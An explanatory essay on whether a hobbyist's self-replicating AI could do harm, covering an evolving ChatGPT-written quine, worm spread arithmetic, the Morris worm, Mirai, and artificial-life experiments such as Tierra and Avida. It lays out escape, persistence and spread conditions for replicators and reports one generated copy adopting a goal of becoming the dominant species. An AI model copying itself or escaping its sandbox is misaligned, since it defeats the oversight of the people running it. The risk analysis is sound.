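# Could a hobbyist's self-reproducing AI be dangerous?

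## The question, and what a hobbyist can bring to it

A self-replicating program makes a working copy of itself, which can do the same in turn. The theory began with the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that a self-reproducing machine needs a description of itself, both as instructions for building the offspring and as text to copy into it. Anything that does this is a replicator, whether or not it is intelligent. If copies sometimes differ from the original and pass on those differences, and some versions leave more surviving offspring than others, the population undergoes Darwinian evolution and can change in directions nobody chose.

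Programmers have long amused themselves by writing small programs that copy themselves. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, have changed what such a project might become, because they can write computer code and some are free to download. A hobbyist here is someone working alone or nearly so, with a home computer or a few hundred dollars of rented computing, who sets out to build an AI that copies itself and perhaps evolves. What would have to happen for that project to do serious harm? The AI's limited ability and the computer's limited speed are good reasons to doubt that it would, but how much they reduce the risk depends on what the hobbyist builds.

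### An amateur replicator

In March 2023 a programmer wrote a short Python script that used ChatGPT to reproduce itself, and later described it in TJF.lol's *Building an Evolving Python Quine with ChatGPT* (2024). A quine is a program whose only output is its own source code. This one instead sent its source code to OpenAI's model with a request for a new version, saved the reply as a file and ran the file. The lineage continued if the new file could do the same. The script requested several children for each parent and moved on to the next whenever one failed. The programmer spent a weekend or two writing it, and the published run lasted a few minutes.

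The original script included a request for improvement, so the copies began to change at once. One version had fewer children as the lineage grew longer, to save resources. TJF.lol thinks it should have done the opposite, because a line that has survived ten generations is more promising than a new one. Another version contained neural network code that it never used. Several contained comments urging their descendants to be diligent and to thrive, and one announced a pause and left no descendants. One copy acquired a goal that was not in the original, to become the dominant species on the planet, and somebody filed a request on the project's page asking the author to switch it off.

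In the longest unbroken run of successes, seven first children in a row reproduced, the last of them twenty files deep counting the original. The programmer found that the copies had only added lines that printed boasts, including a claim to be able to alter the laws of physics, and had left the rest of the code alone. Selection did occur, since versions with broken copying code died out and versions that changed only the printed text survived, but this kind of selection favors leaving the code as it is. TJF.lol also suggests that the system discovered useful prompting techniques by itself, because some of the exhortations resemble phrases known to improve a model's answers. A more ordinary explanation is that the model had seen many such phrases in training, and the account describes no test of whether they helped.

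Every copy of the script was a file on its author's own disk, and TJF.lol reports no attempt by a copy to reach another machine. No copy improved the language model, which ran on OpenAI's computers and stayed the same from the first generation to the last. The author says this limited how much evolution there was to see. Each generation also needed a new call to OpenAI's service, which the company could have refused. The author judged that the experiment never came close to becoming uncontrollable, and an earlier version of the account on TJF.lol ends with the remark that climate change is far more frightening. The last change to the code came within seven weeks of the first, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software.

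### Three kinds of project

"A self-reproducing AI" can mean at least three things, and they differ in where the intelligence is supposed to come from.

A hobbyist might evolve programs from scratch by writing a small program that copies itself with occasional errors, running it inside a closed, simulated computer, and letting selection act on the copies. Artificial life researchers have run such systems since the early 1990s. The systems are cheap and don't use a language model. The programs start with no intelligence, so any clever behavior has to evolve.

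Or the hobbyist might build a small language model that trains its own offspring. The model outputs code that defines a new model and trains it to output that code again, so each generation requires a training run. Hintze (2026) did this in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, using models that are tiny by commercial standards.

The remaining option is to build around a model that someone else has trained. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and copying the file copies everything the model can do. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download and run the weights. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes eight models that the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen group released under a permissive licence, ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. By itself, such a model only produces text. It becomes an agent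 when it is connected to tools that let it run commands and read the results over many steps. The harness is the ordinary software that connects the model to those tools and feeds it instructions. Researchers have tested whether agents can copy their own weights and harness to a new place.

The Python script belongs in this last category, though it is a minimal example. It was little more than a harness, and only the harness replicated, not the outside model that supplied all the project's intelligence.

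### What a hobbyist's computing buys

Training a model and running it require very different amounts of computation. In training, a model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly based on the errors. Pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, uses general text. Inference is running the finished model. Researchers measure the arithmetic in both training and inference in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a large public database of AI models, uses the same unit.

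A standard rule of thumb puts the cost of training at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Roughly two operations per parameter per token go into making the prediction, and four more into working out the correction. Inference needs only the first two, and only for as many tokens as somebody wants to read or write.

A well-equipped hobbyist might own an RTX 5090, a graphics card for games that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs*. NVIDIA gives its peak rate as 209.5 trillion operations a second for a kind of 16-bit arithmetic common in training, compared with 165.2 trillion for the previous model, the RTX 4090. Real training runs don't sustain the peak rate, so 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, a little under half the newer card's peak, is a reasonable round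 figure. At that rate, one card running continuously for a year (about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds) would perform about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and use some 5,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

This probably overstates what a hobbyist can do. Hintze used an RTX 5090 to train a 0.6-billion-parameter model on about two billion tokens. The job took three days, compared with about one by the rule of thumb at 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, partly because another model had to write the training text first. The round figure is still good enough to compare with some actual training runs.

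| Training run | FLOP | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|
| A model of 113 million parameters | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 17 hours |
| A model of 0.6 billion parameters on 12 billion tokens | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 5 days |
| Qwen3-0.6B, pre-training only | 1.3 × 10²³ | 41 years |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6,700 years |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 146,000 years |

The smallest run is one of the test cases in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026). The Qwen figure applies the rule to 0.6 billion parameters and the 36 trillion tokens on which the Qwen Team trained the whole family. Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and Grok-3, a later model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It rates its GPT-4 estimate as low in precision, but even if that estimate were wrong by a factor of three, the wait would still be thousands of years.

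The second and third rows compare models of the same size. Twelve billion tokens is 20 per parameter, the ratio that *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* takes from earlier research as the best use of a fixed training budget. Qwen3-0.6B had 60,000 tokens per parameter. A hobbyist can therefore train a language model from scratch in a working week, but it will have read one three-thousandth as much text as Qwen3-0.6B and should be expected to know correspondingly little. The 41-year figure also excludes the later stages of training, in which the Qwen Team's small models learned from its large ones.

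Renting hardware still leaves a hobbyist with far less computing power than professionals have. Hintze puts the cost of two days on an H200, a data-centre chip, at $100 to $200, and in that time it did what the home card did in three days. A few hundred dollars therefore buys roughly an extra week of home-card time. By comparison, Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, which is the output of about 1.8 million home cards.

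A hobbyist can run a much larger model than they could pre-train. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, and a model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 when each weight is stored in four bits, which loses some accuracy. Hintze ran models of up to that size locally in this way. By the rule of thumb, pre-training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B would take one card about 2,200 years, but a hobbyist can download the trained model and use it.

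Limited computing power is therefore a severe obstacle for a hobbyist who hopes to develop intelligence from scratch, but a mild one for a hobbyist who starts with a model someone else has trained. It limits how many copies the second hobbyist can run, how fast they run, and how large a model each can use, but the first copy can still be intelligent.

One objection even to the severe half of this is that the table shows what training costs with known methods, and methods not yet discovered might cost less. *Is it possible to prevent AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites an estimate by the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that a home computer from 1995 would be enough for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the range of abilities a person has. To be safe, the essay would go back to hardware from about 1985. If the estimate is even roughly right, every hobbyist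 already owns more than enough computing power. But it assumes someone who knows how to write the program, and nobody does. Finding the method may take a great deal of computing, and the estimate gives no reason to expect a lone amateur to find it first.

Even people who are very worried about AI do not treat a single home card as the pressing problem. *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, from If Anyone Builds It, defends a legal limit on private ownership of computing and suggests setting it at around eight H100s. Nine of these powerful data-centre chips would cost at least $270,000. It also warns that the need for enormous computing power will not last forever.

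### What would count as dangerous

People who disagree about whether a hobbyist's replicator is dangerous may have different outcomes in mind. The mildest is a nuisance that affects mostly the hobbyist, such as a full disk, an unexpected bill, or an afternoon of cleaning up. In a costly outbreak, the program spreads through strangers' computers and does millions of dollars or more in damage, but people eventually contain it and repair what it broke. A catastrophe means deaths on a large scale, or a lasting loss of human control over systems that people depend on. Two people who agree that a replicator could cause an outbreak but not a catastrophe may still disagree about whether to call it dangerous.

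To harm the wider world, a replicator has to meet four conditions, none of which the Python script met. It has to get out of the machine it started on, through a flaw in its sandbox (the closed computing environment meant to keep it in), through carelessness, or because its maker lets it go. It then has to keep running, on hardware whose owners do not want it there or that somebody pays for. It has to spread, which means that each copy must make on average more than one new working copy before someone removes it. This average is the reproduction number, R. Finally, it has to be able to do harm, or become able to, either by evolving or by self-improvement (raising its own capability).

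The three levels of danger require different capabilities. A nuisance can happen even if the program never leaves the hobbyist's own machines. To cause an outbreak, the program must escape, persist and spread, but it needs hardly any skill at doing harm, since copying alone can overload the machines it reaches. A catastrophe requires either a very capable program or very bad luck in which machines it reaches.

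A more capable model would presumably be better at getting out, keeping itself running and finding new machines, so the conditions could all come to hold together. It would therefore be a mistake to give each one a small probability and multiply them as though they were independent. But capable models are large and need expensive hardware wherever they go, and Hintze expects that the covert spread of a current one would be easy to detect. A program with no intelligence in it can be a few kilobytes long and run on almost anything.

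## How programs without intelligence spread and do harm

TJF.lol's script used a language model to write each new copy, but a program doesn't need intelligence to copy itself. Von Neumann worked out a method for this on paper in the 1940s, and it can fit in two lines of code.

### Using a description twice

Von Neumann showed that a machine can build a copy of itself using a description that leaves out the description itself. The machine first follows the description to build the new machine, then copies the description and adds it to the new machine. If the description had to include itself, it would need to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

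His machine has three parts. The constructor, A, reads a description and builds what it specifies. The copier, B, copies a description without interpreting it. The controller, C, runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the copied description into the new machine. φ(X) denotes a description of X. When the machine is given φ(A + B + C), the constructor builds a new A + B + C, the copier makes a second φ(A + B + C), and the controller joins the two. The new machine is identical to its parent, including the description it carries, even though the description doesn't describe itself.

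A quine does this with text. Here is one in Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The text stored in *s* is the description. The last line uses it twice, once as a template for both lines of the program and once as the plain text that replaces %r in that template. The result is the same two lines.

The scheme also shows how offspring can inherit a change. Suppose the machine has another part, D, that plays no role in reproduction. An error in copying the description of D gives the next machine a different D, and that machine passes on the altered description. An error in the description of A, B or C is more likely to leave a machine that can't reproduce. TJF.lol's longest line of descent, in which only the boasts changed, fits this pattern.

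Most self-copying programs don't need the trick, because a computer stores a program as a file, and the operating system can copy that file as easily as it copies a photograph. Since copying is easy, the danger of a program depends much more on where its copies end up and how long they last there than on whether it can copy itself.

### When copies multiply and when they die out

The reproduction number R is the product of three quantities:

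R = attempts per copy per day × chance that an attempt succeeds × days before removal

Suppose each copy makes 1,000 attempts a day to set up another, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and a copy lasts 15 days. Then R = 1,000 × 0.0001 × 15 = 1.5. If people find and remove the copies after nine days, R is 0.9.

That six-day difference determines whether the outbreak grows or dies out. If it starts with 100 copies, generation *n* adds 100 × Rⁿ new ones. At R = 1.5, the tenth generation adds about 5,800 copies, bringing the total to about 17,000. At R = 0.9, the tenth generation adds about 35. Later generations keep shrinking, and the outbreak ends with a total of about 100 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1,000 copies, including the first 100.

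A program can fail 9,999 times out of 10,000 and still spread, as long as it makes enough attempts. People can stop it without catching every copy if they push R, the average number of new copies each copy makes before it is removed, below 1. Halving the chance that an attempt succeeds reduces R as much as halving the time before removal.

R also falls as an outbreak grows, because more attempts hit machines that already have a copy or have been repaired. If attempts land at random, an R of 1.5 drops to 1 once a third of the vulnerable machines have been copied to or repaired. For any starting R above 1, that fraction is 1 − 1/R. A replicator that cannot find new kinds of machine can therefore spread to only a limited number of machines, though that number may be large.

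### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another over the internet, then a network mainly for researchers. It was a worm, a program that spreads by itself, whereas a virus in the strict sense needs people to pass it on, usually unknowingly. A friend said Morris wrote the program just to see whether it could be done, and Morris said he did not intend it to do damage.

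The trouble came from the program's rule for machines it had already infected. It could check whether a machine had a copy and leave it alone if so. Morris thought administrators might make their machines falsely report a copy, so he had the program copy itself anyway about one time in seven, which was far too often. As the worm infected more of the machines it could reach, more of its attempts landed on machines that already had it. A machine that received 70 such attempts would gain about ten extra copies, each using processor time and making attempts of its own. R counted in machines could fall below 1 while the number of copies on each machine kept rising, and many machines slowed until nobody could use them. Michael Rabin, the computer scientist whose work on randomness had inspired the rule, later said Morris should have tried it on a simulator first.

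The first reports of the worm came in at 9 p.m., according to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), an investigation by Congress's auditing agency. By early morning the worm was running on thousands of computers, including some at NASA's Ames Research Center and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. People lost computing time and the hours they spent getting machines working again, but the worm destroyed no files and revealed no passwords.

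Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. The usual figure is 6,000, which GAO traces to an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of the machines at MIT. Someone then applied that proportion to the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet, but other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network put the total at 1,000 to 3,000 machines and the losses at $100,000 to $10 million. The $100,000 figure must be too low, because Ames and Livermore alone reported losses of $72,500 and $100,000.

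Many sites stopped the worm by disconnecting from the internet, which left it with fewer chances to spread. By late the next day, programmers at the University of California, Berkeley had posted repairs for the flaws it used, which made its attempts less likely to succeed. Administrators cleared their machines, and by Friday evening, two days after the release, the worm was gone from most sites. The response was still disorganized. Disconnected sites had trouble hearing about the repairs, staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice, and some manufacturers had not supplied their own repairs more than a month later.

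The variety of machines on the network also limited the damage. The main part of the worm ran on only two makes of computer, and only under one family of operating system. Clifford Stoll, a systems administrator who helped fight the worm, wrote that it would have disabled all fifty thousand machines on the network if they had all run that system.

Morris became the first person convicted of a felony under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. On appeal, the Second Circuit held in *United States v. Morris* (1991) that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter the machines, but not that he meant to cause the loss. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

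### Mirai

Mirai was a worm that infected cheap devices on home and office networks, such as security cameras, video recorders and routers, and made them into a botnet, a collection of hijacked machines that one operator controls. Three young men wrote it, one of them a student at Rutgers University, and all three later pleaded guilty. *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, a retrospective by Bursztein, one of the researchers who studied the worm, gives a feud among people who ran and played online games as the likely reason for its creation.

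Each device infected with Mirai searched for others, but a separate program under the operator's control installed the new copies, so Mirai was not a pure self-replicator. The arithmetic of R still applies. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reports a peak of 600,000 infected devices. The researchers could watch the outbreak from its first minute because they monitored a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that Mirai's searches kept hitting.

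In Mirai's early hours on August 1, 2016, the number of infected devices doubled about every 76 minutes. If removals were rare at that stage, each infected device caused a new infection roughly every 110 minutes. A device that stayed infected for a day would then have infected about 13 others, making R, the average number of new infections per infected device, about 13. The one-day stay is an assumption, and the growth soon slowed. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 11,000 infected devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. If the number had kept doubling every 76 minutes, it would have passed 500 million by then. In September it stayed between 200,000 and 300,000, which means R averaged about 1. Restarting a device cleared the infection, but new infections replaced the lost ones at about the same rate.

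Even the early growth was slower than that of older worms. Code Red had doubled every 37 minutes and Blaster every nine. Antonakakis and colleagues give possible reasons, including the weakness of the devices and a bottleneck in the operator's own servers.

The operators used the devices for denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines send so much traffic to a target that it cannot respond to its real users. Each machine has to send only a little of that traffic. The French hosting company OVH reported an attack from 145,000 devices that peaked at a trillion bits a second, or about seven million bits a second per device, which a home internet connection can carry. Bursztein notes that OVH's figure is well above what the researchers saw in other attacks, but the attack on the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs, at 623 billion bits a second, was also a record for that site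 by a wide margin.

On September 30, 2016, the person thought to be Mirai's main author published its source code, and other people began running botnets with it. Three weeks later, one of these botnets attacked Dyn, a company that helped translate website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Dyn estimated that about 100,000 devices took part, according to The Register's *Mirai, Mirai, pwn them all, who's the greatest botnet on the whole?* (2017). Many people in the United States and parts of Europe could not reach Amazon, PayPal, Reddit or Twitter for much of the day, although nobody had attacked those sites. The operator seems to have been targeting game services, including Sony's PlayStation Network, which used Dyn. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue, according to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*

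The botnet that attacked Dyn shared no infrastructure with the original Mirai botnet, and *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a timeline from the security company Censys, describes the attacking botnet's operator as unidentified. So Mirai's best-known outage was probably caused by someone else using the published code. For a hobbyist, publishing a self-reproducing program may matter as much as losing control of it.

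In late November, another variant knocked out the home routers of 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. Its author, Daniel Kaye, was a professional hacker rather than a hobbyist, and a Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000 to attack a competitor. But the German outage was an accident. He told the court that he had meant to take control of the routers quietly, without stopping them from working. Like Morris, he had misjudged what his program would do to the machines it reached.

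### What brought Mirai down, and how far

By the end of February 2017, Mirai had shrunk to about 100,000 devices. Three networks accounted for about 30% of the fall. Telefónica Colombia had more infected devices than any other provider, but the number fell by 98.5% between September and February. At the Vietnamese provider VNPT, it fell by 90%. Antonakakis and colleagues take this as a sign that some operators acted against Mirai. In Germany, Deutsche Telekom could send repairs to its customers' routers automatically, and the burst of infections there faded soon after it did. Some internet providers also restricted infected customers to a short list of safe websites until the customers dealt with the infection. According to Engadget, this worked very well.

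The arrests came later and reduced infections less, because by then many people had the code. One security company counted 184,258 infected addresses in the year to the end of July 2017 and 34,062 from July to September 2017. The second period is much shorter, so the fall is smaller than it looks, and The Register reports that other experts doubted whether better security had much to do with it. Four years later, *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* (Noroozian, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) still ranked Mirai's variants among the dominant families of malicious software for such devices. Mirai's variants were still spreading after its creators had pleaded guilty, whereas the Morris worm was gone from most sites in two days.

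The difference probably has a lot to do with who looked after the machines. In 1988 most of them belonged to research sites with administrators, some of whom were experts. The owner of an infected camera often doesn't know anything is wrong, and the manufacturer may have no way to send a fix.

### Neither program learned anything

Neither the Morris worm nor any single version of Mirai became more capable as it spread. The damage came from the number of copies and from what the infected machines were connected to.

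Mirai changed over time in a way that resembles Darwinian evolution, but the variation came from the people who programmed it. Antonakakis and colleagues collected 1,028 samples of its code and identified 33 separate groups of control servers. Variants competed for the same devices, and some removed their rivals from machines they took over. *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, a later study that used 7,500 decoy devices, found that the programmers copied strategies from their competitors. Michael Bailey, who worked on the 2017 study, told Engadget that every new type of chip required human work, at least to rebuild the program for it.

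The people who changed their versions most didn't do best either. The group of servers with the most traffic, which was behind the Dyn attack, showed no trend of change in its code. Another group changed very quickly and ranked 19th of the 33. This is weak evidence about what makes a botnet grow, because it covers only 33 groups, ranked using one internet provider's records. But it does suggest that a replicator can be the most successful one without improving.

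### Do ordinary worms stay bounded?

People often argue against alarm by pointing out that humanity has survived decades of self-copying programs. They give two reasons to expect this to continue. First, each ordinary virus or worm depends on particular weaknesses and cannot get around a serious effort to repair them. Second, these programs cannot extend their abilities, so one that locks people's files for ransom does not go on to take control of their cars, however many computers it reaches.

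The Morris worm was fragile. It disappeared in two days because skilled people dropped their other work to get rid of it. Mirai is a harder case. A single version was easy to defeat wherever someone could repair the devices, as Deutsche Telekom did, but people kept producing new versions and many devices went unrepaired. How fragile a program is therefore depends on both the program and the people maintaining the machines.

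The claim about abilities fits both cases better, since neither program gained a new ability by itself. But it limits only the kinds of harm a program can do, not the amount. Experts told GAO that a slightly enhanced Morris worm could have erased files on the computers it reached, or gone unnoticed for weeks while altering them. The actual worm didn't damage files because its author hadn't programmed it to, and its lack of intelligence wouldn't have prevented such damage.

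Later worms, such as WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, did destroy data. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* examines what would happen if AI helped more people write worms like these. It identifies the main bottleneck as the supply of very good methods of entry that work on widely used software. In a pilot survey, security experts and skilled forecasters expected AI help to multiply annual damage from these worms by two to five, to tens of billions of dollars, which implies several billion a year without it. The sample was small and the study stresses how uncertain the numbers are, but they describe programs that cannot learn, and they are far above any damage attributed to Morris or Mirai.

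The argument is reasonable against catastrophe but weak against costly outbreaks. It still doesn't rule out a simple program reaching machines on which lives depend. The case against catastrophe also depends on the fact that only people could improve these programs. It wouldn't apply to a replicator that evolved new abilities or carried a language model able to rewrite its code.

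## What evolving programs have achieved, and the computing needed for intelligence

The Morris worm and Mirai had only the abilities that people wrote into them. Artificial life researchers have tried to get self-copying programs to do more by letting the copies vary and undergo selection. These programs have developed very limited abilities that nobody wrote. A hobbyist could repeat most of these experiments at home and might hope that a longer run on a faster graphics card would produce something intelligent. Several people have tried to calculate how much longer the run would have to be.

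### Tierra's parasites

Tierra is a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray described in 1991. Ray wrote one self-replicating program by hand, in a simple language that only the simulated computer could run, and placed it in the memory. The program and its descendants copied themselves into free space, and random errors changed some of the copies. The programs competed for memory and processor time, and those that reproduced fastest left the most descendants. Ray gave them no task, so their success depended only on how well they got themselves copied.

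The programs diversified. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), a paper on the theory of self-copying systems, mentions that symbiosis and parasitism appeared. A parasite in Tierra had lost its own copying code and ran a neighbor's instead. Losing that code made it shorter and so faster to copy, and parasites did well as long as they had enough hosts nearby.

Evolution can therefore produce programs that exploit other programs, even when none of them is intelligent and no one intended it. But the parasites were simpler than their hosts, and *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes Tierra's dynamics as interesting but limited.

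### Avida and the hardest function

In Avida, a later system, selection depends on more than how well a program copies itself. A program that performs a particular calculation gets more processor time, so it reproduces faster.

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to test whether copying errors and selection could build a function that needs many instructions working together. Fifteen of the ancestor program's 50 instructions did the copying, and the other 35 did nothing, which left room for change. Each population held 3,600 programs on a grid, and every new copy overwrote either its parent or one of the parent's eight neighbors. Copying errors replaced about one instruction in 400 with a random one from the language's 26, and sometimes added or removed an instruction.

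The researchers gave programs extra processor time for performing any of nine logic functions, each of which takes one or two 32-bit strings and outputs another. The language has only one logic instruction, *nand*, which outputs 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere else, so a program has to build the other functions by combining nands. Performing one of the simplest functions doubled a program's processor time. The hardest function, EQU, outputs 1 wherever the two strings agree. It takes at least five nands, and performing it multiplied processor time by 32. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write themselves had 19 instructions.

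| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

No population evolved EQU when it was the only function rewarded, although these populations tried more programs on average (21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded). There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of the ancestor's length, so a population has almost no chance of finding EQU by trying them at random. The successful populations reached EQU through simpler functions that were already rewarded. No particular simpler function was essential, since each was missing from at least one of the 23 programs whose offspring first performed EQU. The difference between 46% in the first row and 34% in the second could be due to chance.

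Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful line of descent mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th change. The program that first performed it had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Eighteen of the 111 changes reduced fitness when they happened. One of the most harmful came immediately before EQU appeared, breaking a simpler function and cutting the program's fitness by more than half, but EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed it.

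The experiment needed very little computing. One population executed about 10¹⁰ simulated instructions (3,600 × 30 × 100,000). The researchers had a cluster of 64 Pentium III processors. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues have since reported running three billion instructions a second in their own simulated language. Avida's instructions are probably slower to simulate, but a hobbyist today could still expect to repeat the whole study without renting computers.

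This is good evidence that blind variation can produce a working function that nobody wrote, but it took a lot of help. People chose the nine functions and rewarded each step up more than the last, and a programmer can write the resulting function in 19 instructions.

### Replicators that nobody wrote

Ray and the Avida researchers both started with a handwritten replicator. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues asked whether one could arise from random code. They started with 131,072 random strings, each 64 bytes long, in a language with ten instructions. In every round they paired the strings at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a program, and split it back into two strings. The running program could overwrite both strings. The researchers didn't score the strings or select among them.

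In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-replicators took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Only three runs in 1,000 showed a takeover within the first 128 rounds, compared with 22% of runs when the researchers planted a working replicator, so replicators were rarely there at the start. They also didn't depend on random mutation, since about half of the runs still produced a takeover with mutation switched off and the pairings fixed in advance. The researchers conclude that most replicators came from programs rewriting themselves and one another.

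Whether replicators appeared depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, nearly every run produced replicators within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the researchers saw none after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could write was 60 bytes long. They also saw none in a variant they designed to allow a 25-byte replicator. They say length is probably not the whole explanation, but the pattern is reassuring, because a program able to enter other people's computers is much longer than 60 bytes. Nothing in these results suggests that one would assemble itself by accident.

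These replicators improved after they appeared, though the improvement was all in how they copied themselves. In a simulation of the Z80, a 1970s processor, the first ones copied themselves a couple of bytes at a time, and several variants coexisted. Later ones used the chip's instructions for copying whole blocks of memory and displaced the earlier variants.

### Why these systems stall

Selection in these worlds favors whatever leaves the most copies, and thinking is usually a poor way to do that, because a program that spends time calculating has less time for copying unless somebody rewards the calculation. In Walter Fontana's 1990 simulations, in which functions acted on other functions, the whole population often converged on the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. It is about the simplest replicator possible, because it returns itself when applied to itself. Agüera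 y Arcas and colleagues found something similar on a simulated 8080 processor, where the winners always seemed to be two repeated bytes. These worked so well that the researchers never saw a more elaborate design emerge.

Avida's rewards get around this, but only until programs have earned every reward on the list. In the line of descent that Lenski's group traced, the programs performed all nine functions from the 306th change onward, and after that they had nothing left to gain except speed. Tierra's world has even less in it, only memory, processor time and other programs, so it makes sense that its most interesting inventions were ways of using other programs.

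Random changes also damage programs. Most mutations in Avida are harmful or make no difference. In Coreworld, another system from around 1990, researchers introduced a working replicator, which eventually died out because of its own copying errors. A longer program has more places where an error can break it. Harmful mutations can't fully explain the limits of evolving programs, though, because living things have the same problem and still evolved brains.

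Living things have had far more time to evolve than these programs, and far larger populations. One Avida population had 3,600 programs and ran for about 16,000 generations, while roughly 10¹⁹ insects are alive today. Nobody has established how much each of these limits contributes, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues list how much complexity can arise spontaneously as an open question. They suspect, but have not shown, that what they have seen may be only the beginning.

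The simulated worlds are also very safe. A processor can't run a Tierra program directly, so a copy that reached another computer would be a file that computer couldn't run. The Z80 experiment used the instructions of a real chip, but it gave each pair of programs 32 bytes of memory and redirected every address outside those bytes back into them. A hobbyist who evolves programs in this way would have to deliberately give them any access to the outside world.

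### Why nobody evolves software

On April 1, 2016, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy joked on social media that Google was laying off its programmers because it would evolve its software from now on. He then looked for the reason software isn't made this way and found no standard answer. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), Yampolskiy argues that evolutionary methods have never produced nontrivial software from scratch without human help. The famous successes are optimizations, in which people had already framed the problem and the program searched for good settings. He adds that scientists would leave evolutionary programs running forever if long runs kept yielding interesting results, but they don't, and he predicts that nobody will because the output soon stops improving.

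Yampolskiy considers several explanations. He rules out incompetent programmers after so many years of work, and points out that several other difficulties, such as deciding what to reward, also affect human programmers without stopping them. *Can Computers Evolve to Program Themselves Without Programmers?*, a Mind Matters article that quotes the paper at length, picks out two of his remaining explanations: useful programs may lie too far apart for small improvements to lead from one to the next, or Darwin's theory may be incomplete or wrong. Yampolskiy says the second would be an extraordinary claim, but Mind Matters, an outlet skeptical of Darwinian evolution, is more willing to entertain it.

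The Avida results are good evidence against the second suggestion. Mutation and selection built a complex function in 23 of 50 populations and, as Darwin's theory predicts, failed when the researchers removed the intermediate rewards. The same results make the first suggestion more plausible. Most software that people want resembles the last row of the table, because half a spreadsheet program is not worth half as much as a whole one. John Koza, who pioneered the evolution of computer programs, wrote in 2010 that it would be a prevalent way of programming by about 2060. The approach Yampolskiy criticized has not made much visible progress toward that.

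Yampolskiy's own main explanation is a shortage of computing power. He cites an estimate that all the DNA in the biosphere could perform about 10³⁹ operations a second, or 10²² times as many as Tianhe-2, a leading supercomputer of the 2010s. He thinks that enough computing power may never exist. But the estimate includes every cell reading its genes, even in bacteria and grass. A fairer one would include only the part of evolution related to brains.

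### The cost of running evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) make such an estimate in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* They leave out everything before the first nervous systems, because an engineer with electricity does not need to reinvent cell chemistry. They then assume that a simulation has to run every animal's brain to find out which animals do well. Insects are a convenient basis for the estimate because there are so many of them.

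10¹⁹ insects × 10⁵ neurons each = 10²⁴ neurons

They multiply this by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. A very simple model of one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per simulated second. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year means running everything 10⁹ times faster than real time.

10²⁵ neurons × 10³ FLOP a second × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP a second, for a year

More realistic neuron models need at least a thousand times as much computation, and the most detailed perhaps ten million times as much, while cruder models that lump neurons together could need a thousand times less. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP a second. Multiplying their own figures gives a lower limit of about 10³⁴, so the printed one looks a thousand times too low. A computer would have to sustain a speed in the printed range for a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, for a total of between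 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

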